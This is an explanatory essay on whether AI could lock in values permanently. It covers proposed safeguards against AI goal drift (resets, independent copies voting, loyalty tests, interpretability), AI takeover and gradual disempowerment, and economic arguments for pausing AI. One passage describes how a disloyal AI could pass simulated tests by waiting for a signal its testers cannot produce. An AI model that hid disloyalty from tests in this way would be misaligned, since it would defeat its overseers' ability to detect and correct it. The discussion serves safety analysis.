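An AI that is aligned today might not stay aligned. People's values change with hunger, age, social pressure, new information and new arguments. AI developers could perhaps avoid most of these causes, but an AI that does useful work has to keep learning. If its goals were stored in a separate file, learning would not change them. But human values seem to be mixed up with habits, intuitions and ways of thinking, and if the same is true of AI, new experiences could change its goals.

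The meaning of a goal can also change. For example, an AI assigned to preserve democracy might one day have to decide who counts as a voter in a world where minds can copy themselves. Even if it tried to follow its instructions faithfully, it might not be able to determine what they require.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest several defences. The institution could often reset its AI systems to an earlier, thoroughly tested state. For an important decision, it could start fresh copies of the original AI and tell them only what they needed to know. It could give each copy the evidence in a different order, then check whether they agreed. An AI engineer has to learn a great deal, so it could work under supervisors that had learned much less and would have to approve each new design.

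The institution could also put its AI systems through simulated crises to see whether they stayed loyal. An AI that realised it was in a test might behave well only during the test. If the testers were at least as clever as the AI, they could usually spot whatever would give the test away. But a disloyal AI could wait to act until it saw a signal that it could recognise and the testers could not produce, such as the factors of a number too large for the testers to factor. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose supervising any AI that met an unfamiliar situation and examining its internal workings. They think it more likely than not that an institution willing to pay for it could build AI it could understand well enough, but they say this is quite uncertain.

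Majority votes are another defence. Suppose that eleven AI judges each decide a question wrongly 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that six or more are wrong together is

Σ (from k = 6 to 11) C(11, k) × 0.1^k × 0.9^(11−k) ≈ 0.0003

where C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose k judges out of eleven. The majority is wrong about 0.03% of the time. If the judges share every flaw, they are all wrong together and the vote achieves nothing, so the majority is wrong 10% of the time.

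If the institution faced one decision per century in which a mistake would be fatal, eleven independent judges, with their 0.03% error rate, would give it only about a 5% chance of lasting a million years. Nineteen would raise that to about 96%. But if a shared flaw misled all the judges in 1% of cases, the majority would be wrong at least that often however many judges there were, and the institution would probably fail within its first 7,000 years.

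Shared errors are therefore a much greater danger than random ones, and copies of a single AI seem especially likely to have them. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman recommend voting as a safeguard only against drift that is effectively random. They suggest using simpler AI systems to recognise any argument that would mislead every copy and keep it away from them. A cautious enough institution could stop all philosophical inquiry, or even all technological progress, so that it never faced a dilemma it had not already considered. Incoherent values could survive this way because nobody would have the chance to examine them.

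These methods work if somebody notices the problem. Comparing copies reveals a problem when they disagree, but not when they all have the same blind spot. Using AI systems of several designs would help, but the institution would then have to align each one.

Constantly resetting and testing AI systems might also be a serious wrong if they can suffer or have interests that matter morally. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman raise this problem, but point out that it would not stop an unscrupulous founder.

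### Resisting disasters and rivals

Ord has estimated the risk that a natural disaster will cause human extinction or permanent collapse at about 1 in 10,000 this century. An institution that faced the same risk every century would have only a 37% chance of lasting a million years. To last that long reliably, it would have to be about ten times safer from natural disasters than humanity is now.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman give good reasons to think AI could make a social order last for millions of years. Asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten the whole world mainly because their dust could block sunlight for years, killing plants and the animals that eat them. AI systems don't need food and could run on nuclear power. They can't catch biological diseases either, and error correction would remove most of the random variation that a computer virus would need to evolve by itself.

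People are more dangerous because they can plan. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman assume that the institution has no military or economic rival at the start. It could then produce far more loyal AI systems than there were people and, if necessary, assign one to watch each person constantly. They estimate that renting computing power equal to a human brain cost about $10 an hour in 2022. At that price, watching one person would cost about $88,000 a year, and watching eight billion would cost $700 trillion, or about seven times the output of the world economy. The price of computing has fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade. After a decade at the faster rate, watching everyone would cost about $2.3 trillion a year, which the world could afford, but at the slower rate it would still cost more than $100 trillion.

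Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman doubt that such complete surveillance would be necessary. The institution might only have to stop people from building weapons that could destroy it everywhere at once, raising a force comparable to its own, or leaving for parts of space it did not control. People might otherwise live freely, and the institution could even let them vote to change it. They are least sure about computer security, since a single attack might do worldwide damage if power were highly centralised. The danger would be greater if the AI systems were alike and had the same weaknesses.

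Historically, having no strong rivals has not made states safe. *Apparent Strength Conceals Instability* collects cases of states that collapsed or had unrest at the height of their power, though it notes that its examples are selective. Xerxes inherited the Persian Empire when it was the largest the world had seen, and immediately faced rebellions in Babylonia and Egypt. In the simulation in *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states*, 30% of states collapse from within and neighbours annex the rest, but all the largest empires collapse from within.

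However, these empires fell because of people. The simulated ones collapse when there are no longer enough elite positions for everyone who wants one, and aligned AI officials would not compete for them. An institution run by AI could avoid this kind of collapse if its AI were aligned and any human rulers did not quarrel among themselves.

It is harder to see how the institution would become dominant. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider agreement between powerful countries a bigger obstacle than cost. They speculate that AI could help, because governments that distrusted one another could jointly design an AI system to enforce a compromise and give it the weapons to do so. The governments would then have to trust the AI instead of one another's promises, and they would have to arm it before anyone had seen how it behaved with weapons.

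### Karnofsky's weak point

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, argued in a series of essays that this could be the most important century in history, partly because advanced AI might fix the shape of society for billions of years. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, Karnofsky (2021) admitted that lock-in was one of the weakest parts of his case and called his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". That discussion linked to informal notes by Jess Riedel, who later co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*. The paper therefore develops Karnofsky's argument in much more detail but does not independently support it.

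Karnofsky writes mainly about "digital people", people who exist as computer simulations. They need not age or die, and whoever controlled the computer could watch everything they did and reset their world if anything important changed. He thinks such technology could remove most of the causes of past instability, but competition between societies might persist. The economist Robin Hanson's main criticism was also about this competition. A government with complete control over its own people would still have to worry about attack from outside.

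Karnofsky gives three reasons why this competition might end. The first country to develop advanced AI might, within months, gain a technological lead equivalent to several centuries of progress. The major powers might divide up space by treaty. Or settlements in space might be much easier to defend than to attack. He says he is far from confident about these possibilities. Even if competition continued, he adds, the future might be fairly predictable, because the hardest-working and most aggressive beings could come to occupy most of the galaxy.

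He does not think his wider case depends on lock-in. If AI led to a world that people no longer ran, this would still be their last chance to influence what replaced them, even if that world kept changing for billions of years.

### How sure the authors are

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are more confident about storing values and resisting disruption than about building AI that stays loyal. They know of no credible objection to complete stability, but they cannot show that they have found and ruled out every source of drift. That uncertainty matters a great deal when the target is a risk of 1 in 100,000 per century. Nobody has run an advanced AI system for even one century, and testers could not detect such a rare failure unless they already understood how it might happen.

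They also do not claim that any of this would be possible as soon as AI matched people, since developers might need more time to make it stable. They are especially confident that an institution could last a million years on Earth, because it could do so without any growth, technological progress or new ideas. To last for billions of years, it would eventually have to leave Earth and might meet an alien civilisation at least as powerful as itself. Leaving aliens aside, they think a society lasting a trillion years is more likely than not to be possible, and they would give the idea a probability of at least 20%.

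Finally, they concede that locking in many different sets of values might be impossible. Perhaps any society that thought hard enough about morality would reach much the same conclusions, wherever it started. Different values could then last only in institutions that refused to think about certain questions, and they hope such institutions would be uncommon.

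## How likely is a permanent change, and what might bring it about?

Before AI could preserve a social order for millions of years, that order would have to come to power. Researchers mainly discuss three ways people might lose control of their future. AI systems could seize control, a small group of people could seize it with AI's help, or people could gradually lose influence as institutions stopped needing them. Unlike a seizure of power, which a person or AI system would have to attempt, a gradual loss could happen even if nobody wanted it.

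### AI systems seizing control

The best-known account of an AI takeover comes from Bostrom and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. They think an AI that went through a rapid intelligence explosion could then do whatever served its goals, using people and every resource within reach (MacAskill, 2020, *Are we living at the hinge of history?*).

No person would have to intend this. Developers could cause it by building a very capable system whose goals differed from theirs and finding out too late. But the AI would have to try to gain power, at least as a means to something else.

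Ord estimated in 2020 that the total risk of an existential catastrophe this century is about one in six. He put the risk from misaligned superintelligence at roughly one in ten, almost two thirds of the total. This is a personal judgement, since there have been no AI takeovers from which to calculate a rate.

### A small group taking power

To take over, a small group would need both the intent to seize power and obedient AI to replace the soldiers and officials who might refuse to help. Progress in alignment makes AI less likely to seize power for itself, but may help a few people seize power by making AI more obedient.

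In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill points out that even a world dictator could later give up power or reflect at length on how to use it. He thinks such reflection would become less likely, because a dictator would never have to hear an opposing view. He also expects people who become dictators to be unusually prone to sadism, narcissism, manipulation and psychopathy.

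One country could also come to dominate the world without a coup. If AI capability grows at an accelerating rate, a small lead can soon become an overwhelming one, even if the leading country was only trying to stay ahead of its rivals. MacAskill thinks it "reasonably likely" that a single power or alliance will dominate within decades of AGI, but he does not give a probability.

### Losing influence gradually

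In 2025, Kulveit and colleagues introduced the idea of "gradual disempowerment", in which they expect people to lose influence as AI systems become more capable than human experts in one field after another (described in Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?*, 2026). In the economy, AI would take over people's jobs and then their part in economic decisions. In culture, it would produce much of what people read and watch, and might exploit their psychological weaknesses. In politics, it would run an effective bureaucracy in which citizens had no real say.

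Nobody would have to intend the result, because institutions serve people partly out of a need for them. A government, for example, needs citizens who work and pay taxes. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes mostly sceptical of gradual disempowerment, accepts that governments would have less reason to look after citizens whose work had no economic value, and that ideas harmful to people could spread more easily. Until now, a society whose culture stopped people from working would have fallen behind its rivals, but if AI did the work, that society might keep up.

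Competition could push people to give up control even if they saw the danger. Suppose two rival companies use AI, and one lets it make every decision while the other requires managers to approve each one. If approval takes days and the AI needs only seconds, the cautious company may go out of business, or its board may copy the other to survive.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people lose meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation and never again have a realistic means of regaining it. This could happen to a large and prosperous population whose elected leaders still formally held office. The paper measures people's present influence separately from the probability that they will lose it forever, so a low score for influence does not show whether they could regain it.

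Evidence about how people use AI today bears mostly on the first condition. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real chatbot use, distinguishes disempowerment in particular situations from the permanent, structural kind that Kulveit and colleagues describe. It suggests one way situational disempowerment could become structural. People will probably have to compete with teams of people and AI before they have to compete with independent AI agents. If these teams outperformed people working alone but their work reflected human values less well, a growing share of important work could drift away from those values.

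### Would everyone lose power?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that AI could take everyone's job without taking everyone's wealth. Some people would still own companies, land and computers, and could have AI invest the income for them. Even if AI systems earned wages, governments could tax those wages at more than 50% and give people the money. People would still choose which culture to pay for, and if AI manipulated someone into a miserable life, others would have little reason to copy that person.

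According to the notes, the most doubtful claim is that leaders would lose power. Only a few countries and companies lead in AI, and perhaps dozens of people control them. If developers had solved alignment, these people would have truthful and extremely capable advisers to warn them that they were about to lose control. The notes include a guess that a world in which everyone loses power despite successful alignment is a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. They give no probability for any of these three outcomes.

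Formal power and wealth do not always bring real control. British tax officials collect money in the King's name, but he has almost no say in how the government spends it. Owners of capital also depend on a state that protects their property, and if that protection fails, those who cannot earn a wage have nothing to fall back on. However, the monarchy's loss of power looks more like a seizure than a gradual decline, because people who wanted that power executed Charles I and deposed James II.

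The argument for gradual disempowerment is therefore more convincing as a claim that most people would lose power than as a claim that everyone would. It may make little difference to a person without capital whether AI systems or a few hundred owners run the world, but it affects whether the change is permanent, because those owners could still decide to change course.

Jedlička makes a different objection, which is that people would fight back. He accepts that Kulveit and colleagues include social feedback, but says they include only feedback that strengthens the trend towards disempowerment. People respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened. A rumour that a sound bank will fail can make its customers withdraw their money and so cause it to fail. Fear of losing control to AI could similarly lead to mass protests or new laws long before people had lost control.

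This makes a smooth decline less likely without making a permanent change unlikely. Jedlička expects events to branch, reverse or shift suddenly, and does not predict that people will keep control. Serious unrest could give a small group an excuse to seize power. He uses historical comparisons mainly to suggest what might happen, so his argument does not give a probability.

### What could make the outcome last

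Whoever or whatever gains power, the outcome is permanent only if the usual causes of change no longer operate. MacAskill's 2025 essay describes several developments that could stop them. He assumes that AGI has a reasonable chance of arriving within our lifetimes and would speed up technological progress so much that many of these developments would come within years or decades.

AI-enforced institutions are the most deliberate route to permanent change, because founders would have to choose rules and build AI systems to uphold them. MacAskill adds that this would not require a single world power. Two countries could make a binding treaty if each could verify that the other's military and police AI would obey it. Both might want such a treaty to avoid war, without intending to determine the distant future.

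People would want to live longer even if they had no political aims, but rulers who did not die could hold power indefinitely, and they would have a selfish reason to do so. MacAskill imagines Stalin copying his own mind in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with the copies.

Even a ruler who died could pass on his values if people could design their successors. After AGI, most new beings would probably be AI systems whose preferences somebody had chosen. A dictator could create a population that sincerely supported him, so he would not need to watch it. Democracies could have a milder version of this problem. Max Planck suggested that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones with better ideas replace them. If moral progress works the same way, parents and companies could stop it by giving every new mind today's values, even if they were only trying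 to raise good children or sell decent products.

People might also learn to alter their own beliefs and desires. A religious believer could make himself incapable of doubt, and a party member could prove her loyalty by making it irrevocable. Social pressure might lead ordinary people to make whichever opinions were respectable at the time permanent in themselves. Some of these changes would leave a person with no reason to undo them, as when somebody chooses to want to obey a teacher and to go on wanting it. Such changes would threaten the long-term future mainly if the people who made them also held power for a very long time.

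Space settlement could make the distribution of power permanent if star systems were much easier to defend than to attack. Whoever arrived first could keep what they had claimed, and auctioning star systems would favour whoever was richest at the time. This could happen even if settlers only wanted to keep their property. MacAskill and Moorhouse include races to grab resources in space among the challenges that an intelligence explosion could bring. The Forethought essay estimates that a civilisation able to collect most of the Sun's output would need only minutes or hours of that energy to send small spacecraft to every star system in the galaxy, and to other galaxies, at close to the speed of light.

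That part of the argument depends heavily on defence staying easier than attack. MacAskill acknowledges that defence has never stayed easier for long. Castles and trenches favoured defenders until attackers found ways to overcome them. He thinks the advantage could last if defenders still had it once people had invented every major technology, but nobody knows whether they would.

### Lock-in escape velocity

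Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggested that founders could secure stability in stages, and MacAskill later called a similar process "lock-in escape velocity". In his example, the leaders of a world government can very probably stay in power for ten years, which they use to secure another twenty, and then forty more. If this is possible, the point of no return could come long before anybody knows how to make a government permanent.

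Some invented numbers show how much the doubling matters. If a government had a 10% chance of losing power in every decade, it would have practically no chance of lasting a million years. Now suppose the 10% risk applied to each stage instead, with the first stage lasting a decade and each later stage lasting twice as long as the one before. Seventeen stages would cover about 1.3 million years, and the government's chance of surviving all of them would be 0.9^17, or about 17%. If the risk in each stage were 1%, the chance would be about 84%.

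The hard part is doubling the period each time without adding to the risk. Leaders might secure ten years in power by arresting their opponents, but doing so would not help them make AI systems that stay loyal for centuries. MacAskill's argument works best if technology advances quickly enough to provide each new method before the old one fails.

He has more evidence that people would try to entrench their power. Pope Innocent III launched a crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, in 1209. It killed about 200,000 of them over twenty years, and the sect had disappeared from Europe by 1350. Stalin, Hitler and Pol Pot also purged their rivals. Such attempts can fail, though, and Pol Pot's government lasted less than four years.

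### The estimates and their basis

In his essay, MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future (a measure of how widely the possible outcomes are spread) to fall by about a third this century. He thinks most of that fall will come from causes other than human extinction or AI taking power from people.

His estimate could mean a one in three chance of lock-in, but it could also mean that events this century will change the odds without settling the outcome. Suppose, to simplify, that the future will be worth either 0 or 100 and that each is equally likely today. The variance would fall by a third if events this century made one of those outcomes about 79% likely. It would also fall by a third on average if there were a one in three chance that this century settled the outcome completely and a two in three chance that it left the odds unchanged.

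The estimate is also a judgement rather than the result of a model. MacAskill supports it partly with Metaculus forecasts, which at the time gave a 90% chance of AGI by 2100 and 77% by 2045. Those forecasts combine many people's judgements about when AGI will arrive, not about whether its effects will last. He thinks explosive technological and industrial growth is more likely than not if advanced AI arrives. He does not give separate probabilities for AI-enforced institutions, undying rulers, designed populations, self-modification or the permanent division of space, so readers cannot check how they add up to a third.

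### Do effects wash out over time?

MacAskill wrote the essay to answer people who think the effects of almost anything done today will eventually fade. They see extinction as the exception because it is permanent, so they think people who care about the distant future should concentrate on preventing it.

He begins his reply by questioning the exception. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation. If none did, he gives roughly even odds that aliens would eventually settle this part of the universe. Together, these guesses imply only about a one in four chance that nobody would replace humanity. Preventing extinction would then mostly affect who occupies this part of the universe. If the replacements were likely to be just as good, preventing extinction would be worth about 75% less than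 if nobody replaced humanity.

An AI takeover is an even clearer case, since the AI systems would probably build their own civilisation. Anyone who thinks this would be bad in the long run must believe that some lasting civilisations are better than others and that present events can affect which one exists. MacAskill argues that they then have no strong reason to dismiss similar judgements about, say, whether the United States or China comes to dominate the world.

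That reply works only against people who make an exception for AI takeover. To those who think the effects of a takeover would fade too, MacAskill says that past upheaval does not prove that upheaval will continue. A roulette ball, for example, moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but always comes to rest.

The comparison makes permanence easier to believe, but it does not help anyone predict the result. A change could be permanent even if nobody could predict whether it would be good. MacAskill wants to show that people can predictably improve the future, which requires knowing which actions would improve it as well as knowing that their effects would last.

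### Hanson on immortality and competition

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review of MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, Robin Hanson argues that the book confuses two ways values could stop changing. A single immortal power could take over the world and forbid change, or many competing groups in a stable environment could keep evolving until the most successful values became the most common.

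Hanson doubts that immortality would lead to a takeover or even keep values stable. A world of competing immortals is easy to imagine. Companies, cities and nations can also outlive any person, and their values often change a great deal. Software does not age, but programmers keep changing it, and it tends to stop working properly over time. He also doubts that an AI's values would be separate from the rest of its mind.

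Hanson concludes that MacAskill's argument needs something like Bostrom's sudden takeover, which he considers unlikely. MacAskill maintains in his book that slower changes involving many AI systems could also be dangerous, but Hanson objects that MacAskill does not try to show how they would make values permanent everywhere. Hanson adds that even a power that ruled Earth for a very long time would have to compete with aliens in roughly a billion years.

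The 2025 essay supplies some of what Hanson said was missing, though it does not reply to him by name. Officials could compare later AI systems with a stored original, which no company or city can do with its founders. Rivals could keep their territory indefinitely if defence stayed easier than attack. MacAskill now argues that a small lead in AI could grow until one country faced no serious rival. Whether these arguments succeed depends on unsettled questions about alignment, weapons and the speed of AI progress. If several powers remained evenly matched and could still conquer one another, they would probably have to keep changing to survive, and Hanson's objection would hold.

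Competition does not necessarily prevent a permanent change. Hanson accepts that competition may eventually make values converge on its own, though he expects this to happen much faster if a central authority regulates it. Values could win without anyone choosing them, and they might not be good for people. MacAskill would rather limit competition to give humanity time to deliberate about its values. Hanson replies that any authority strong enough to do that could itself impose permanent values, a risk he says MacAskill fails to consider.

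### Is this the most influential time in history?

The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote that "we live during the hinge of history". MacAskill argues in his earlier paper that this is quite unlikely. He defines people's influence as how much good they can expect to do by spending a given amount of money or time directly, rather than saving it for others to use later. Under this definition, Parfit's claim means that people alive today are among the most influential of the astronomical number who will ever live.

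MacAskill argues that we should start by treating ourselves as a random sample of everyone who will ever live. If a trillion trillion people are still to come, the chance of being among the million most influential is one in a million trillion. If only a hundred trillion are to come, it is one in a hundred million. To raise even that chance to one in ten, the evidence would have to be about ten million times more likely if we were among the million most influential than if we were not. A medical trial that barely reaches the usual standard of statistical significance gives a factor of about three. MacAskill wrote that arguments about superintelligence were informal and had received little criticism from outsiders.

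He also thought people were more likely to have reasoned badly than to have discovered that they lived at such a special time. More than two thousand years ago, the Chinese statesman Li Si urged his ruler to unify the world because it was "the one moment in 10,000 ages".

MacAskill concedes that the present is unusual in some ways. Everyone still lives on one planet, so a single person can influence a large share of civilisation. Economic growth is also extraordinarily fast, and it cannot last. Even at 2% a year, after 10,000 years the economy would have to produce 10^19 times its present output for every atom in the galaxy. If rapid change creates the best chances to shape the future, those chances probably fall within the next few thousand years, but this does not tell us whether they come now or in three centuries.

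Mogensen (2022), his colleague at Oxford, replied in *The hinge of history hypothesis* that the calculation assumes humanity will survive, while people who call this the hinge of history usually do so because they fear it might not. If the size of the future population is uncertain, the right starting probability is the average of 1/N, where N is the number of people still to come, in millions. That can be far larger than one divided by the average of N. For example, if N is equally likely to be 1 or 1,000, the average of 1/N is about 50%, but one divided by the average of N is about 0.2%.

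In Mogensen's example, there is a 10% chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion people is the last. The probability that we are among the million most influential people alive now or in the future is then at least 0.1 × 1/7,700, or about 1 in 77,000. That is about ten trillion times MacAskill's figure of one in a million trillion.

This correction supports the fear of extinction more than the fear of lock-in. Almost all of the higher probability comes from futures in which humanity soon dies out and we have few successors to compete with. For a future in which humanity survives for a very long time under fixed values, the starting probability is still tiny, so believing in lock-in requires strong evidence. Such evidence may be growing, because rapid progress in AI gives people a reason to single out this century that Li Si did not have for his.

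MacAskill also argues that influence has increased over time and will probably keep increasing. An educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms, knew nothing of most threats to humanity, and accepted slavery and torture. MacAskill thinks such a person would have done more good by passing money on to us, and that we should expect our descendants to know better than we do.

Mogensen finds it puzzling that MacAskill calls earlier people less influential, because they shape everyone who comes after them. MacAskill can do so only by classing some of their effects on later people as investment and excluding those effects. For instance, he counts time spent persuading people to become altruists as investment, but seems to count lasting changes to a society's values as direct influence. Mogensen adds that even if direct spending has become more valuable over time, investment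 may have become more valuable at the same rate, in which case the trend would give no reason to save.

MacAskill has since moved closer to the view he criticised. 80,000 Hours titled one section of its podcast interview with him "Will was wrong(ish) on AI timelines and hinge of history".

A permanent change could also happen in our lifetimes without making us influential in his sense. His paper imagines a hunter-gatherer who had the chance to shape the whole human future but could not have known it. He calls such a moment pivotal but not influential, because nobody could have deliberately used it to do good.

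## When is it rational to wait if a mistake cannot be undone?

People who want to wait until they know more about whether superintelligence will change life permanently could support either of two opposite policies. Waiting to build means companies delay developing or using superintelligence. Waiting to prepare means governments let development go on and put off laws, safeguards and institutions until the evidence is clearer.

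Supporters of each policy say it keeps options open. In March 2023, more than 1,000 researchers and executives signed an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, so that developers could first agree on safety rules. The laboratories did not noticeably pause, according to Oman Observer's *The right way to regulate AI*. The economist Joshua Gans is wary of such delays. He argues in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024) that regulators may discover some harms only once people are using AI, and that they can restrict it then.

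People who want to pause AI development and people who want to delay regulation can both be right, because they want to preserve different options. A pause preserves the option of not building superintelligence, while delaying regulation preserves the option of regulating it differently or not at all. To decide between them, people need to know which option would be harder to get back and how much they would learn while waiting.

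### The value of an open choice

Economists first worked out the value of keeping options open when they studied threats to nature. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) showed that uncertainty about an activity's environmental costs can be a reason to restrict it. The economist Claude Henry reached a similar result the same year and called it the "irreversibility effect".

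OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains the idea with a forest that its owner could clear for farming. Farmland would be worth D₀ in this period and D₁ in the next. The standing forest is worth V₀ now and V₁ later, but nobody will know V₁ until the next period, when scientists may have found something valuable in the forest. If E means expected value, the owner's choices are worth:

- clear now: D₀ + D₁
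- preserve forever: V₀ + E(V₁)
- wait, then choose: V₀ + E(the larger of D₁ and V₁)

Waiting is never worse than promising to preserve the forest forever, because an owner who waits can still preserve it. Waiting can also be better than clearing now, even when clearing now is better than preserving forever. A conventional analysis that compares only clearing now with preserving forever may therefore lead the owner to clear too early. This is true even if the owner doesn't dislike risk, since every comparison uses plain averages.

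Business investment has the same structure. Pindyck (1990) points out in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* that companies usually can't recover what they spend on a project but can often delay it. In their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*, Avinash Dixit and Pindyck treat the chance to invest later as an asset, which they call a "real option". A company gives up this asset when it invests, so it should count the asset's value as part of the investment's cost.

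That can change the decision a great deal. Suppose a project costs I and its value drifts randomly by a typical σ a year. If the interest rate is r, and the income lost by waiting is the same percentage of the project's value, the company should invest only when that value reaches

V* = I × β/(β − 1), where β = ½ + √(¼ + 2r/σ²)

With r at 4% and σ at 20%, β is 2, so the company should wait until the project is worth twice its cost, or 3.7 times its cost if σ is 40%. But this company learns just by watching prices, and no market price shows whether a superintelligence would be safe.

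People do seem to reason this way. A laboratory experiment by Rauchs and Willinger (1996), reported in *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, found strong support for Henry's prediction that people who expect to learn more will commit themselves less now. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* argues that this effect holds more widely than economists had recognised, but finds that it fails when people are very unwilling to accept less now in return for more later.

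There are few estimates of how much keeping a choice open is worth in practice. A study of forests in Costa Rica, described by the OECD, found that uncertainty justified more conservation but mattered much less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as how to count the forests' benefits to other countries. By contrast, in a survey of only 158 people about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa, the chance to wait a year and learn more was worth over 75% of what people would pay on average for the improvement.

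### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that building superintelligence now has an 80% chance of a result worth +100 and a 20% chance of an irreversible disaster worth −300. The expected value is 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = +20. Never building it is worth 0, so someone who had to decide today and cared only about expected value would build it.

Now suppose that people can wait, at a loss of 10, and learn whether the system would be safe. They then build it only if it would be, gaining 100, and otherwise get 0. The expected value of waiting is 0.8 × 100 − 10 = 70, which is much better than building now.

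Waiting improves the expected outcome only because people might learn that the system is dangerous. Learning that it is safe would not change their decision, since they were going to build it anyway. There is a 20% chance that they learn it is dangerous and avoid a loss of 300, so the expected benefit of waiting is 60. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the expected loss from the delay is smaller than that benefit.

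If people learn nothing while they wait, they make the same gamble later and have lost 10, so waiting is worth only +10. The learning is therefore worth 60 to someone who is waiting anyway, but being able to wait is worth only 50 more than building now. The decision whether to wait depends on the 50. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, distinguishes two similar measures, one from environmental economics and one from Dixit and Pindyck's work on investment.

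Irreversibility matters as much as learning does. If people could switch off a dangerous system after losing 30 instead of 300, building now would be worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 30, or +74. Building at once would then be slightly better than giving up 10 for advance warning.

### When waiting stops paying

Even a poor test can justify the delay. Suppose that tests during the delay would catch a dangerous system with probability s and never reject a safe one. Waiting is then worth 10 + 60s, which is more than 20 if s is greater than one in six.

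But testing helps only if someone acts on the results. If tests caught half of all dangerous systems and leaders heeded only 30% of the warnings, leaders would stop just 15% of dangerous systems. Waiting would then be worth 19, slightly less than building now. A research programme that did nothing to make leaders more willing to stop might not be worth the delay it needed.

Responding to harm can also require another kind of AI to switch to. Gans warns that by the time harm appears, one way of building AI may have advanced so far that switching to another is impractical. He compares this with nuclear power, where early choices made for military reasons had a lasting effect on civilian reactors. He would fund research into several kinds of AI, even if one of them dominated the market.

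Waiting can be worthwhile even if it reveals nothing, as long as people use the time to make the system safer. If a delay cut the risk of disaster from 20% to 15%, it would be worth 0.85 × 100 − 0.15 × 300 − 10, or +30. Calculating how long to wait is harder, and Bostrom has built a timing model for it. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues more generally that delay is better only if people will be better informed later or the action will have improved. The post also treats reversibility as a matter of degree and warns that waiting can mean missing an opportunity.

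A rival can close that window. Suppose that while one developer waits, a less careful rival might build a system with a 40% risk of disaster. The expected value of the rival's attempt is 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 300, or −60. If the probability that the rival builds is r, waiting is worth

(1 − r) × 80 + r × (−60) − 10 = 70 − 140r

This falls below 20 when r is more than about 36%. The careful developer then does better to build now, despite a one in five chance of disaster.

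The calculation assumes that a rival's success would be as good as one's own. If the rival's success were worth 0 to the careful developer instead of 100, waiting would stop being worthwhile at 25%. The calculation also assumes that building first would stop the rival. If the rival would go ahead anyway, hurrying adds the danger from one's own project without removing the danger from the rival's.

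Two developers could also each believe they are the careful one. If each thinks there is a 50% chance the other will build, each expects waiting to be worth 0 and building 20, so both build, even though both would have preferred to wait together, which is worth 70. An agreement that each could verify would help by lowering r, so the value of waiting here depends as much on diplomacy as on research.

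Learning can even be dangerous. *Irreversible Failure Reverses the Value of Information* (Kirk, 2026) studies situations in which people respond to bad news in ways that cause a permanent collapse. For example, lenders who learn that a government is close to default may stop lending and so make it default. Accurate information about a rival's progress in AI could similarly start a race, but it could also calm people who wrongly believed that the rival was about to win. This risk is therefore a reason to consider how people will react to information, but only sometimes a reason to withhold it.

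### Caution can have permanent costs too

Climate policy shows that irreversibility does not always favour waiting. Some people argue that governments should put off cutting emissions because climate science is improving quickly, and money spent on a wind farm or a carbon-free steelworks cannot be recovered if warming turns out to be mild. But the OECD points out that warming continues while governments wait, and that it may be irreversible too. Option value, the benefit of keeping choices open, can therefore be used to argue for either delaying emissions cuts or making them early.

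The two losses may not be equal. A country that has spent too much on clean power can stop building and keep the power stations it has. A country that has emitted too much can emit less in future, which is enough to correct a small mistake but not a large one. The comparison therefore depends on how large the mistake might be and whether anyone could undo it. The comparison is especially difficult when nobody knows the probabilities. The OECD thinks option value can still help then, as long as waiting would provide better information about them.

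Delaying superintelligence could also cause permanent losses. Gans cites a study by Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo, which found that patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after American companies faced the possibility of wider legal liability. If superintelligence could cure diseases, people who died during a delay would never benefit, even though humanity could still have the cures later. On a person-affecting view, the loss to people alive today would be a large part of the harm from waiting.

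Putting off preparation needs its own calculation. Suppose that safeguards cost 10, would completely prevent a loss of 300, and have a 20% chance of being needed. Introducing them now costs 10. Waiting for a warning saves that money if the danger never appears, but if the warning comes too late, people lose 300. If w is the probability that a warning of real danger comes in time, waiting costs on average

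0.2 × [10w + 300(1 − w)] = 60 − 58w

This is less than 10 only if w is above 86%. If the safeguards cost 50, waiting would be better if w were above 20%. It is therefore hard to justify postponing cheap safeguards, but expensive ones can wait if people are reasonably confident in the warning. Whether warnings do come early enough has to be determined from evidence, not from this calculation.

### The precautionary principle

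Many laws and treaties apply the precautionary principle to uncertain dangers. The principle has weak and strong forms. The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted in 1992, contains a well-known weak form. It says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures where there is a threat of serious or irreversible environmental damage. This lets governments weigh costs, and it is an argument against waiting to prepare.

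Strong forms of the precautionary principle put the burden of proof on whoever wants to do something risky. The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists and campaigners issued in 1998, says that those who propose an activity should bear this burden, rather than the public. Applied to AI, this is an argument for waiting to build it. The 2023 letter came close to this position by asking for rules that would make advanced AI "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The Oman Observer article also interprets the letter as an application of the principle.

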